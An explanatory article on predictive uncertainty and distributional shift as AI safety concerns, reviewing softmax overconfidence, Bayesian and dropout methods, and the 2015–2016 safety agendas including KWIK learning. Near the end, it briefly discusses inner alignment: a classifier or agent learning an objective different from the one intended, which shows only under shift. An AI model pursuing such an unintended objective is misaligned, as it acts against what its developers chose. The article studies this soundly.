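# Predictive uncertainty as an AI safety property, 2015–2019

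## What is predictive uncertainty, and why did neural networks lack it?

Predictive uncertainty is a number, or a whole probability distribution, that expresses how unsure a machine learning model is about a particular prediction. For example, a forecast of "60% chance of rain" includes a measure of uncertainty that a forecast of "rain" leaves out. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups of researchers argued that such measures matter for safety, because if a system signals that its output is unreliable, a person can step in before anything happens. Without that signal, the person can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The researchers were mainly concerned with neural networks, which had become the most accurate tools available for recognising images but mostly gave no trustworthy measure of their uncertainty.

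A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, developers collect examples that people have labelled and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The opening chapter of Yarin Gal's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), is titled *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know* and gives an example of how this can go wrong. A website identifies dog breeds from users' photos, using a network that has trained on many photos of dogs and sorts them well. If someone uploads a photo of a cat, the network still returns a dog breed, because it has no category for cats and no way to decline. Gal thought the site could reasonably return a guess rather than refuse, as long as it also indicated that the photo lay outside its training data.

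The training photos come from the training distribution, which is loosely the whole population of photos the developers could have drawn from, with its own mix of breeds, cameras and lighting. The deployment distribution is the population of photos the site receives once it opens to the public. Developers usually test a classifier on photos they held back from training. A good result is good evidence about future photos from the same population, but much weaker evidence about photos from any other. A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use is a *distributional shift*. The shift can be mild. For example, if the training photos came from breeders' catalogues and users send blurry snapshots taken indoors, no single photo need look odd. An *out-of-distribution input* is an individual case of a kind the training data did not contain, such as the cat. Gal's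 more serious examples were an MRI scan showing a structure new to the diagnostic system and a road scene unlike anything in a self-driving car's training.

People who judge stated confidences mostly use the standard of *calibration*, which is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of all the predictions a model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should turn out right. This is a property of groups of predictions, so nobody can check it on one photo. It is also a weak demand on its own. If half the dogs on the site are Labradors, a program that answers "Labrador, 50%" to every photo has perfect calibration and no use. And calibration holds relative to a population: a network whose percentages are accurate for dogs may still attach 95% to a cat. (Measurements from 2017 onwards showed many modern networks to be overconfident even on familiar data.)

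### Why a softmax score is not confidence

Classifiers do output something that looks like a confidence. The last step in most of them is a function called softmax. The network computes one raw score per category, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(category k) = exp(score k) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + …]

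Softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Gal called them "normalised scores", which is a more careful description. Because the outputs must add up to 1 over the listed breeds, there is no way to assign any of that total to "none of these". The outputs also depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 3 and 1 produce exactly the same outputs as −47 and −49, so if a photo of a cat greatly lowered every breed's score, the outputs would not show that overall drop.

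*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) starts from a deeper problem, that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". The paper's reason is that training settles on one function, though many different functions would fit the same examples about equally well. These functions agree near the training data, which constrains them, but diverge far from it, where nothing does.

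With two categories, softmax depends only on the gap s between the two scores, and gives the first category a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s). Suppose that, for an input far from the training data, three functions that fit the examples equally well give gaps of 10, 4 and −2, and so probabilities of 99.995%, 98% and 12%. A developer who kept only the middle function would get 98%, which implies an error about once in fifty cases, while one who averaged all three probabilities would get 70%, which implies an error about three times in ten. The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the gaps first gives 4, which softmax turns back into 98%, hiding the disagreement between the functions.

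The problem gets worse as the input moves away from the data. Suppose the three gaps grow in proportion to that distance, so that twice as far out they are 20, 8 and −4. The single function now gives 99.97%. The average of the three falls to 67%, because two functions give near certainty to one category and the third gives near certainty to the other. The single function's probability therefore rises towards 100% where there is least reason to believe it. Gal and Ghahramani illustrated this with a sketch in which an input well outside the training range gets probability 1.

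Gal and Ghahramani also tested a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rotated a picture of a 1 through twelve positions, and the network labelled the first five pictures as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Then they ran each picture through the network 100 times with some of its units randomly switched off, a method they called Monte Carlo dropout, so that each run used a slightly different function. For the middle pictures, the scores of different digits overlapped heavily, and the softmax output for a digit could land almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They remarked that one would expect such a model to ask a person for the label. The example is a single digit chosen to illustrate a point, so it is little evidence of how often the problem arises.

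Networks that predict a quantity instead of a category don't even produce a softmax score. In the same paper, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa and had them predict values well beyond the end of the record. The ordinary network gave a flat and plainly wrong value with no sign that it was uncertain. The version with dropout switched on was also wrong, but its error band widened. With one common type of unit, the band kept growing with distance from the data, while with another it levelled off. The error band therefore depended on assumptions built into the network, and a developer who picked the wrong type of unit would get a misleadingly narrow band.

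Softmax scores still have some value, because they often drop on unfamiliar inputs, though this isn't guaranteed. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports an AUROC of 84% for one dataset, meaning that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input had an 84% chance of receiving lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. The paper calls 84% "modest", and its analysis covers the easier setting, where high accuracy is possible and the labels contain little noise. It also notes that softmax confidence was still the only measure of uncertainty in most networks then in use.

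### Two kinds of not knowing

The three functions above disagreed because there was not enough data to determine which of them was right. Researchers call this uncertainty about which model is right *epistemic uncertainty*, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data themselves, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, if a photo is so dark that a whippet and an Italian greyhound look alike in it, a million more equally dark photos won't help tell them apart. Gal's definition of epistemic uncertainty included doubt about the right weights for a given network and doubt about whether it is the right sort of network.

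Many authors call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". Gal avoided these terms because more precise measurement also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a better camera makes it easier to tell a whippet from a greyhound. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about recording additional features of each case.

The label also fails in the other direction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where more training data never reduces epistemic uncertainty. Inputs come in two types, and all the training data are of the first type, with labels set by fair coin flips. Second-type inputs all have the same label, either 0 or 1, determined by a hidden bit that has no effect on the first type. A model trained on these data is therefore completely uncertain about the label of a second-type input. This uncertainty is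 epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. More first-type data cannot reduce it, though a single second-type example would remove it.

Young's case is deliberately artificial, but the cat is in much the same position, because no number of additional dog photos would settle what the site should do with it. The problem persists even when the second type appears occasionally. In a slightly noisier version where one training example in 10,000 is of the second type, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after the first 5,000 examples. "More data" in the textbook definition therefore has to mean data of the relevant kind, which is a serious qualification when the worry is about inputs nobody thought to collect.

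### Splitting the uncertainty into two numbers

To tell the two kinds apart for a given input, one needs several plausible models instead of one. They might be runs of a network with dropout left on, or separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). The usual yardstick is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability is. For two categories,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in units called bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits, a fair coin has 1, and a probability of 0.95 has about 0.29.

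Average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the result: that is the total uncertainty. Then take each model's own entropy and average those. What remains after subtraction is disagreement:

disagreement = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains the second term as the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true model, so researchers treat it as the aleatoric part. They treat the difference, called mutual information, as the epistemic part. The three sets below each contain four models, and each model gives the probability that a photo shows a beagle.

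| The four models' probabilities | Total (bits) | Average of each model's own entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish them. In the first row the models agree that the photo is a toss-up. Labelling more photos like it would waste money, and it makes more sense to get a better photo, ask someone who can look at the actual dog, or accept the odds. In the second row every model is nearly sure but they contradict each other, so most of them cannot be trusted here. The developers need labelled examples of this kind of input, and until they have them, a person should decide. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a team that picks photos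 for labelling by total entropy will spend its effort on ambiguous photos like the one in the first row.

The third row shows a weakness in the method. Two models lean towards beagle and two lean away, which most people would call a disagreement, yet the formula gives only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a known fault of the measure, which comes out too low when the models' answers are vague but different. They also stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", because the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

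Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected the definitions in use and found that they contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, computed with many different methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean that both rank the inputs identically). The aleatoric estimates were about as good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the epistemic ones, which should not happen if the two measure separate things.

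This may not matter much for a warning alone, since a total of 1 bit is reason enough to hold off in every row of the table. The split matters only when someone has to decide what to do next. But much of the later safety argument relied specifically on the epistemic part, which should rise when the world stops resembling the training data, and that part is harder to measure.

### What a practitioner had in 2015

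The remedy had existed in principle for more than twenty years. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, so it averages over the whole range of plausible functions. Gal traced the idea to David MacKay's work of 1992 and Radford Neal's of 1995, but few people building image classifiers used it. Gal and Ghahramani complained that the versions available then doubled the number of parameters for a network of the same size, took longer to train, and did not improve on existing techniques. *Known Unknowns* (2016) describes a true Bayesian treatment as often computationally prohibitive, and adds that the classical statistical alternative, the bootstrap, which retrains the network on many resampled copies of the data, scales badly to deep networks.

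Gal attributed the lack of uncertainty estimates partly to habit. Engineers had working architectures that they had studied closely, and they were unlikely to start again with an unfamiliar kind of model that was harder to explain to colleagues and no more accurate. His thesis therefore set out to extract uncertainty from existing networks. In July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described conventional networks as lacking reliable uncertainty estimates.

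An image classifier in 2015 might be more accurate than any before it, but it returned one answer for every input, along with a softmax score. A network trained only to tell dog breeds apart could give a score of 98% to a clear photo of a beagle and the same score to a photo of a cat.

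## How did the agenda documents of 2015 and 2016 make distributional shift a safety problem?

Machine learning researchers had already studied distributional shift when AI safety became a subject of wide public argument in 2015. They mostly treated it as a problem of accuracy. For example, a classifier does worse on a new collection of photos, and someone has to adapt it. Over the next year and a half, a few researchers writing agendas for the field began to treat it as a cause of accidents and to ask that models detect their own failures.

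### The research priorities of January 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the earliest of these agendas, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), with input from the attendees of a conference on the future of AI. It became the basis of an open letter, which had over 8,000 signatures according to their 2016 article version of the same title.

The agenda divides AI robustness work into verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity (making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't behave badly anyway), security and control. Unfamiliar conditions fall under validity. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and φ may be false in the real world. For a website that identifies dog breeds from photos, φ would include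 the assumption that every photo shows a dog. If someone uploads a photo of a cat, the proof is still correct but no longer covers the site's behaviour.

Russell and colleagues also pointed out that the guarantees of statistical learning theory mostly cover data drawn independently from one fixed population, a setting they called "somewhat unrealistic". Even in that setting, they wrote, the guarantees require prohibitively large samples. For the longer term, they wanted to know whether and how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts", and noted that little work existed on this.

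In its section on control, the agenda asked for research on identifying the situations in which a machine should hand over to a person, with automated vehicles as the test-bed. It did not propose that the machine recognise those situations from its own uncertainty. It doesn't discuss calibration, and it discusses uncertainty only in asking how an agent should reason when it hasn't worked out all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Anomaly detection appears only as a tool for containing a dangerous system. The agenda therefore covers both the false assumption and the handover to a person, but it doesn't propose a signal from the model to connect them.

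### Steinhardt's complaint about engineering

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, was much more specific about distributional shift in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), an essay for other AI researchers. He argued that AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge, even in the short term, and tentatively that it deserves extra precautions in the long term.

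He argued for ordinary engineering care because machine learning models tend to be opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood. By "fragile" he meant that a model's performance can become arbitrarily bad when the distribution shifts. He cited Daumé and Marcu, who tested a program that identifies and labels names in text. It was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another, superficially similar one. His complaint that models are monolithic also concerned shift. When developers chain several models together, each one suits the inputs it was trained on, and changing one model alters the inputs of the next.

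Steinhardt used "poorly understood" to mean that engineers could not predict when a model would work. They knew it would work on its training distribution but had very few practically useful results beyond that. He thought his colleagues would find this uncontroversial but were doing very little about it.

Steinhardt discussed these faults separately from global catastrophic risks, such as AI-aided cyber-attacks and powerful systems pursuing overly narrow goals. None of his five research directions for reducing long-term risk concerned distributional shift. This fits his argument elsewhere in the essay that an AI can acquire knowledge more easily than values, because a system with false beliefs can notice that its predictions fail, while its values may never be corrected. But the correction of a false belief can come too late, as when a diagnostic system misreads a new kind of scan and gets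 no feedback until long after the patient's treatment has begun.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Steinhardt and five colleagues wrote the next agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which drew partly on informal writing that two of the six had already published. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wanted to bring safety into mainstream machine learning. When Google announced the paper that June, Olah complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

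Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system, and they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the system may have the right objective and still act badly because it learned from too little data, from badly chosen data, or with a model too simple for the task. Distributional shift belongs to this last group, in which a robot with the right objective can do harm because its model of its surroundings is wrong.

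The agenda documents predicted that the problem would grow as systems became more autonomous. A system that only gives recommendations to a person can usually do only limited harm, while one that runs an industrial process can cause harm that people may be unable to correct.

The seventh section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on "distributional change", starts from the observation that everyone sometimes faces a situation that experience has not prepared them for, such as flying an aeroplane or looking after children for the first time. Amodei and colleagues thought the key skill in such situations, and often a rare one, was recognising one's own ignorance. Machine learning systems lacked this skill. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Some of the group had seen this while training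 such systems.

The other cases are hypothetical. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or encounters a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. A classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. An agent managing a power grid wrongly but confidently detects a shortage in one region, sends more power there, and overloads the grid. In the last case, a safety check itself fails. A robot uses a vision network to check whether its path is clear, but if the scene differs enough from the network's training data, the check can fail silently and the robot sets off as if the path were clear.

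Formally, developers train a model on one distribution, p₀, and use it on another, p\*. They usually have plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p\*. The goal is a model that (1) often performs well on p\* and (2) "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

A system can meet either requirement without the other. A recogniser that gets half the words wrong in a noisy street, but marks those words as doubtful, fails the first and meets the second. One that gets 95% of words right and rates every word at 99.9% does the opposite, and its user has no way to find the other 5%. In the medical example, the patient's safety depends on the second requirement, because a doctor will only look again if something prompts it. Amodei and colleagues ultimately wanted statistical assurances about how often such failures would happen. (The Machine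 Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, went further the same year and asked under the name "inductive ambiguity identification" whether a learner could be guaranteed to detect the cases its data leave open.)

### Reweighting the old data

The simplest technical route assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs x changes but the relation between an input and its correct label y does not, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). For example, a noisy recording of the word "yes" is still a recording of "yes", and the new setting just contains more noisy recordings. A developer can then reuse the old labelled data by *importance weighting*, which gives each example the weight

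w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

Because p₀(x) × w(x) = p\*(x), the weighted average error over the training population equals the ordinary average error over the new one.

Suppose 90% of the training recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, and the recogniser misreads 5% of the clean ones and 40% of the noisy ones. Its overall error is 8.5%. In the new setting the proportions are reversed, so each clean recording gets a weight of 1/9 and each noisy one a weight of 9. The recogniser's error there will be the weighted error, 0.9 × 1/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 40% = 36.5%. The developer can calculate this without labelling any new recordings, and can also retrain the recogniser on the weighted examples.

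This stops working when the two populations are very different. Suppose noisy recordings make up only 1 in 1,000 of the training population, so that each gets a weight of 900, and the true error is still 36.5%. A sample of 1,000 recordings then contains one noisy recording on average. If it contains exactly one and the recogniser misreads it, the estimated error is about 90%. If the recogniser gets it right, the estimate is 0.5%. The estimate is also 0.5% for the roughly 37% of samples that contain no noisy recordings.

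The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight, which is the sum of p\*(x)² / p₀(x) over all inputs. This sum becomes very large when some inputs are common in use but rare in training. It can even be infinite, for example when both populations follow bell curves with the same centre and the new one has at least twice the variance of the old. And if the training data contain nothing like the new input, as with the cat, there is no example to reweight.

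Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. They considered this particularly serious for safety.

The alternative they described is to assume that something else stays fixed, such as what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, even as the disease becomes more common. Suppose a hazy patch appears in half of the patients with pneumonia and in 5% of the others. When 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a hazy patch has a 9% chance of having it, and when 20% do, the chance is 71%. The relation between input and label has changed, so the covariate shift assumption is false. The hospital can partly check the new assumption from unlabelled scans, since the share with a hazy patch should rise from about 5% to 14%. However, this approach needs a model of how the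 inputs themselves arise, and such models are even more fragile than ordinary classifiers when their form is wrong.

### Hoping that the truth is among the candidates

Another approach is to assume that the model family is *well-specified* (or *realizable*), meaning that the true relationship is one of those the learner considers. A single model is then best under both the training distribution p₀ and the test distribution p\*, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from limited data. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that models are often misspecified in practice.

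Suppose the truth is y = x², and a developer fits a straight line to data with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the best line is y = x − 1/6, and its slope and intercept are known exactly. At x = 3 the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. Refitting on resampled data would produce the same line every time, so a method that measures uncertainty by comparing refitted models would give an uncertainty of zero.

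"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested avoiding misspecified models by using very flexible model families, such as large neural networks or even the set of all Turing machines (all possible computer programs), but did not treat this as a complete solution. With finite data, a learner can choose only among programs up to a certain length, and nature might need a longer program or might not be describable by one at all.

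Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests using the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in neural networks. Amodei and colleagues wanted to know whether the variation between networks retrained on resampled data could predict performance outside the training distribution, and whether the peculiarities of neural network training would make that prediction unreliable. Bayesian neural networks have almost no part in the argument. The paper has some 170 references, and it cites Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout once, in the section on safe exploration, for estimating uncertainty about the future reward an agent can expect. It cites a paper on weight uncertainty in the section on reward hacking, as something that may help networks resist inputs designed to fool them.

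### Assuming less

Economists have long worked with models that make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Amodei and colleagues used a version of linear regression as their example:

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0

One partially specified model in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats the output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise v, which averages zero at every input. The model assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, which could be lopsided, or wider for some inputs than for others. The data still determine the weights w\*, and those weights give the smallest squared error even if the distribution of x changes. This depends on the noise averaging zero at every input, which fails if, for example, a straight line is fitted to x². The paper acknowledged that partially specified models were undeveloped in machine learning, and asked whether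 they might only ever suit simple situations or produce very cautious predictions.

*Unsupervised risk estimation* goes further and models only the errors. Given a trained model and unlabelled data from p\*, the task is to estimate how often the model is wrong there. This sounds impossible without labels, but assumptions about how errors relate to each other can be enough. Suppose three recognisers each answer "yes" or "no", each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. Call their error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, and let a₁₂ be the share of recordings on which the first two agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

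2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and likewise for the other pairs. If the agreement rates are 74% for the first and second, 66% for the first and third, and 62% for the second and third, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first recogniser is wrong 10% of the time. The same steps give 20% and 30% for the others.

This method attracted Amodei and colleagues because it might still work under very large shifts. When the new data look nothing like the old, there may be no method that predicts well, but a risk estimator only has to report a high error rate. Its weak point is the independence assumption. Three recognisers trained on clean speech may well make the same mistakes on noisy speech, and if their mistakes are identical, they agree on everything and the method estimates their error as zero. The estimate also isn't a measure of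 predictive uncertainty, because it describes a whole batch of data. A hospital could use it to learn that the system is failing on a new scanner, but not to find out which patient was misdiagnosed.

The last route Amodei and colleagues discussed is to train on many different distributions and hope that a model that performs well on all of them will also perform well on a new one. One of the six researchers had found that this worked in speech recognition. They said developers would need to stress-test such a model on data substantially different from any of its training data, and that it would probably still need some way to detect inputs too novel to predict well.

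### What to do after detecting novelty

Detecting an unfamiliar input is only useful if the system then responds sensibly, and the obvious response is to ask a person. Amodei and colleagues noted that when the output is complex, such as a transcript of a whole sentence, it may be unclear what to ask, though researchers had begun to pinpoint which parts of an output a model was unsure about. In an emergency there may also be no time to ask anyone, and for that case they pointed to methods that fall back on cautious actions known to be safe. As far as they knew, nobody had combined these methods with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

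An agent that can act has more options. It can move closer to a speaker in a noisy room, try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled environment first, or practise listening to accented speech before it needs to understand any. In 2016, reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, made little effort to do such things. Amodei and colleagues thought this might be because researchers trained them in environments too simple to require it.

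The agenda documents described the underlying fault as a bad contract. Software engineers want to know what a component guarantees and under what conditions. Most machine learning systems are guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true.

Amodei and colleagues proposed speech recognition as a demonstration. The task was to train a state-of-the-art recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence was well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcripts were poor, without making it worse on the original data. If one method could estimate its own performance on unfamiliar data across speech, text and images, they would have more confidence in it for novel inputs in general. They ran no experiment themselves, so the evidence in their section on distributional shift that systems fail this way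 is their experience with speech and a review of other people's work.

### How later readings revised the framing

Two of the six 2016 authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, returned to the subject five years later with Hendrycks and Carlini. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into four problems, including robustness (withstanding hazards) and monitoring (identifying hazards). These two correspond roughly to the two halves of the 2016 goal. Separating them makes sense because a system can easily achieve one without the other, and it lets researchers work on detecting failures without also having to prevent them.

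Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, objected that earlier writers had connected shift and safety only by informal analogy. They named *Concrete Problems* as a work that treats both as general concepts without breaking them down. This is partly unfair, because section 7 of *Concrete Problems* distinguishes kinds of shift by which probability stays fixed. But it doesn't identify which kind of harm follows from which kind of shift. Liu and colleagues tried to do this by defining six kinds of shift mathematically and linking safety topics to each.

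| Kind of shift | What changes between training and use | Safety topics attached by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias | The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Wider access to AI research, through smaller training sets |
| Group selection bias | The proportions of known groups among the inputs | Fairness between groups |
| Environmental change | The relation between a misleading feature and the label | Fairness, interpretability, inner alignment, backdoor attacks |
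| Content change | Which features of the input occur together | Interpretability |
| Generalised label shift | The relation between inputs and labels, except that some learned features keep the same distribution within each label | Fairness between groups |
| Open-set label shift | New categories appear | Predictive uncertainty |

Some of these links are much stronger than others. The first row depends on counting broad access to AI research as part of safety, which has little to do with accidents in the 2016 sense. The last row covers the case of the cat on the dog-breed website. Liu and colleagues argue that handling this kind of shift requires a model to quantify its uncertainty about whether an input belongs to any known category. Most methods compute an uncertainty score and reject inputs above a threshold, which is hard to choose because a strict one rejects familiar inputs and a lax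 one lets unfamiliar ones through. Liu and colleagues also describe PULSE, which learns directly to separate known from unknown categories without an uncertainty score, and which performed better than the threshold methods in experiments.

Predictive uncertainty is their answer to one of six kinds of shift, and there is good reason to doubt that it would help much with environmental change. In their example, nearly all the training photos of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier learns to rely on the background and may label a waterbird on land as a landbird. Both the bird and the background are familiar, so there is no particular reason to expect a network that relies on the background to be uncertain. Several networks that learned the same shortcut would agree with each other.

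Liu and colleagues connect this case to *inner alignment*, the requirement that a system pursue the objective its developers trained it on. A classifier that was supposed to recognise birds has learned to recognise backgrounds, and the difference shows in its answers only when conditions change. Similarly, an agent that assists drivers may learn to associate congestion with light if traffic jams occurred only by day in its training environment, and then fail to predict a jam at night. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had classed distributional shift among the accidents that happen even though the designer chose the right objective. On this later reading, a shift can also reveal that the system learned a different objective from the one the designer chose, and greater uncertainty about its inputs would not correct that.

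In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues are also less hopeful about importance weighting in its original form. They note that for complex data such as images, it is often intractable to write down the two distributions exactly, so researchers get the weights in other ways. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a simple model, then a second one that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. This helps with hard cases already in the training data, but it can't give weight to kinds of input that the data lack.

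## Could a learner be guaranteed to know what it does not know?

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a stronger guarantee than Amodei and colleagues did. Their 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight research topics, starting with *inductive ambiguity identification*. Induction means inferring a general rule from examples, and it is ambiguous when several rules fit the examples equally well but disagree about new cases. The task is to build a classifier that detects such cases and asks a person about them only when necessary. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying technical challenge was the same as in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

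They illustrated it with a parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that the network has learned to sort photos by brightness, because every photo of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photo of an American tank on a cloudy one.

The story of the tank-detecting network is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions that contradict each other about what the network detected instead of tanks (the weather, the time of day, the way someone developed the film), and traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues took it from a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in which the network looks for tanks among trees. Dreyfus and Dreyfus already called the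 story a legend in the passage that *Detecting Tanks* quotes. Classifiers do sometimes learn the wrong feature, though. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told the MIRI group that his laboratory had once made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and that a classifier had learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Testing the tank network on more photos from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because brightness predicts the correct label for those too. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could recognise that its training set contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask the user about them. They expected this to require larger training sets and different training techniques.

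Taylor and colleagues also wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and admitted that this might seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning. A system that is right 99.99% of the time and makes 10,000 decisions a day makes about one mistake a day. That is excellent for sorting photos, but not if one mistake could be catastrophic. They were thinking of systems far more capable and autonomous than those of 2016, and expected that people would have to teach such systems human values largely by example. A gap in the examples could then leave a system wrong about what people want.

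### Answer correctly or say "don't know"

A precedent for such a guarantee already existed. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a kind of learning, KWIK for short, that works like a game:

1. The learner receives a set of hypotheses, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The environment secretly picks one of the hypotheses as the true one.
2. On each turn the environment picks any input it likes. The learner either gives an answer or outputs "don't know".
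3. If the answer is off by more than ε, the learner loses the whole game. If the learner outputs "don't know", it sees the correct label, possibly with noise.

To succeed, the learner must keep its probability of losing at or below δ and say "don't know" fewer than a fixed number of times, however long the game lasts.

The game makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Li and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent's behaviour affects what it sees next. Taylor and colleagues gave a military version of this problem, where the Soviets learn that the army is using the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Most guarantees for *active learning*, in which the learner chooses examples for a person to label, would then no longer hold, because they depend on the new photos coming from the same population as the old ones.

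Li and colleagues gave an example in which an agent has to predict the cost of travelling along roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) turns out to cost 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary learner might settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations. A KWIK learner predicts a cost only when the observations determine it. It can predict that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 3 − 1 = 2, because that road's features are the difference between the other two roads' features. The observations don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner outputs "don't know". The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, so this road costs 0, while the ordinary learner would have predicted 1. With d features and no noise, a KWIK learner outputs "don't know"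 at most d times.

### Counting the questions

The guarantee is easiest to prove when there are finitely many hypotheses and the labels contain no noise. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far. If all the hypotheses on the list predict the same label for a new input, it gives that label, which must be right because the true hypothesis is on the list. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", sees the correct label, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. If the list starts with N hypotheses, the learner says "don't know" at most N − 1 times, because each time it deletes at least one hypothesis and never the true one.

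For the tank example, suppose the learner considers only two features of a photo, the type of tank and the weather. Four rules fit the training photos:

| Answer "Soviet" when | Soviet tank, sunny (in training) | US tank, cloudy (in training) | US tank, sunny | Soviet tank, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tank is Soviet | Soviet | US | US | Soviet |
| the day is sunny | Soviet | US | Soviet | US |
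| both are true | Soviet | US | US | US |
| either is true | Soviet | US | Soviet | Soviet |

When a photo of an American tank on a sunny day arrives, the rules disagree, so the learner asks. The answer, "US", eliminates the second and fourth rules. The other two disagree about a photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, so the learner asks again, and the answer, "Soviet", leaves only the rule the army wanted. The learner has asked two questions, one fewer than the limit of three.

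But the learner had to ask about every combination it had not seen. The four rules were the only ones on two features that fit the training data, so the learner had no basis for generalising. With 20 yes/no features and no restriction on the rules, it would have to ask about all 1,048,576 combinations. It could ask fewer questions only if someone had excluded most rules in advance.

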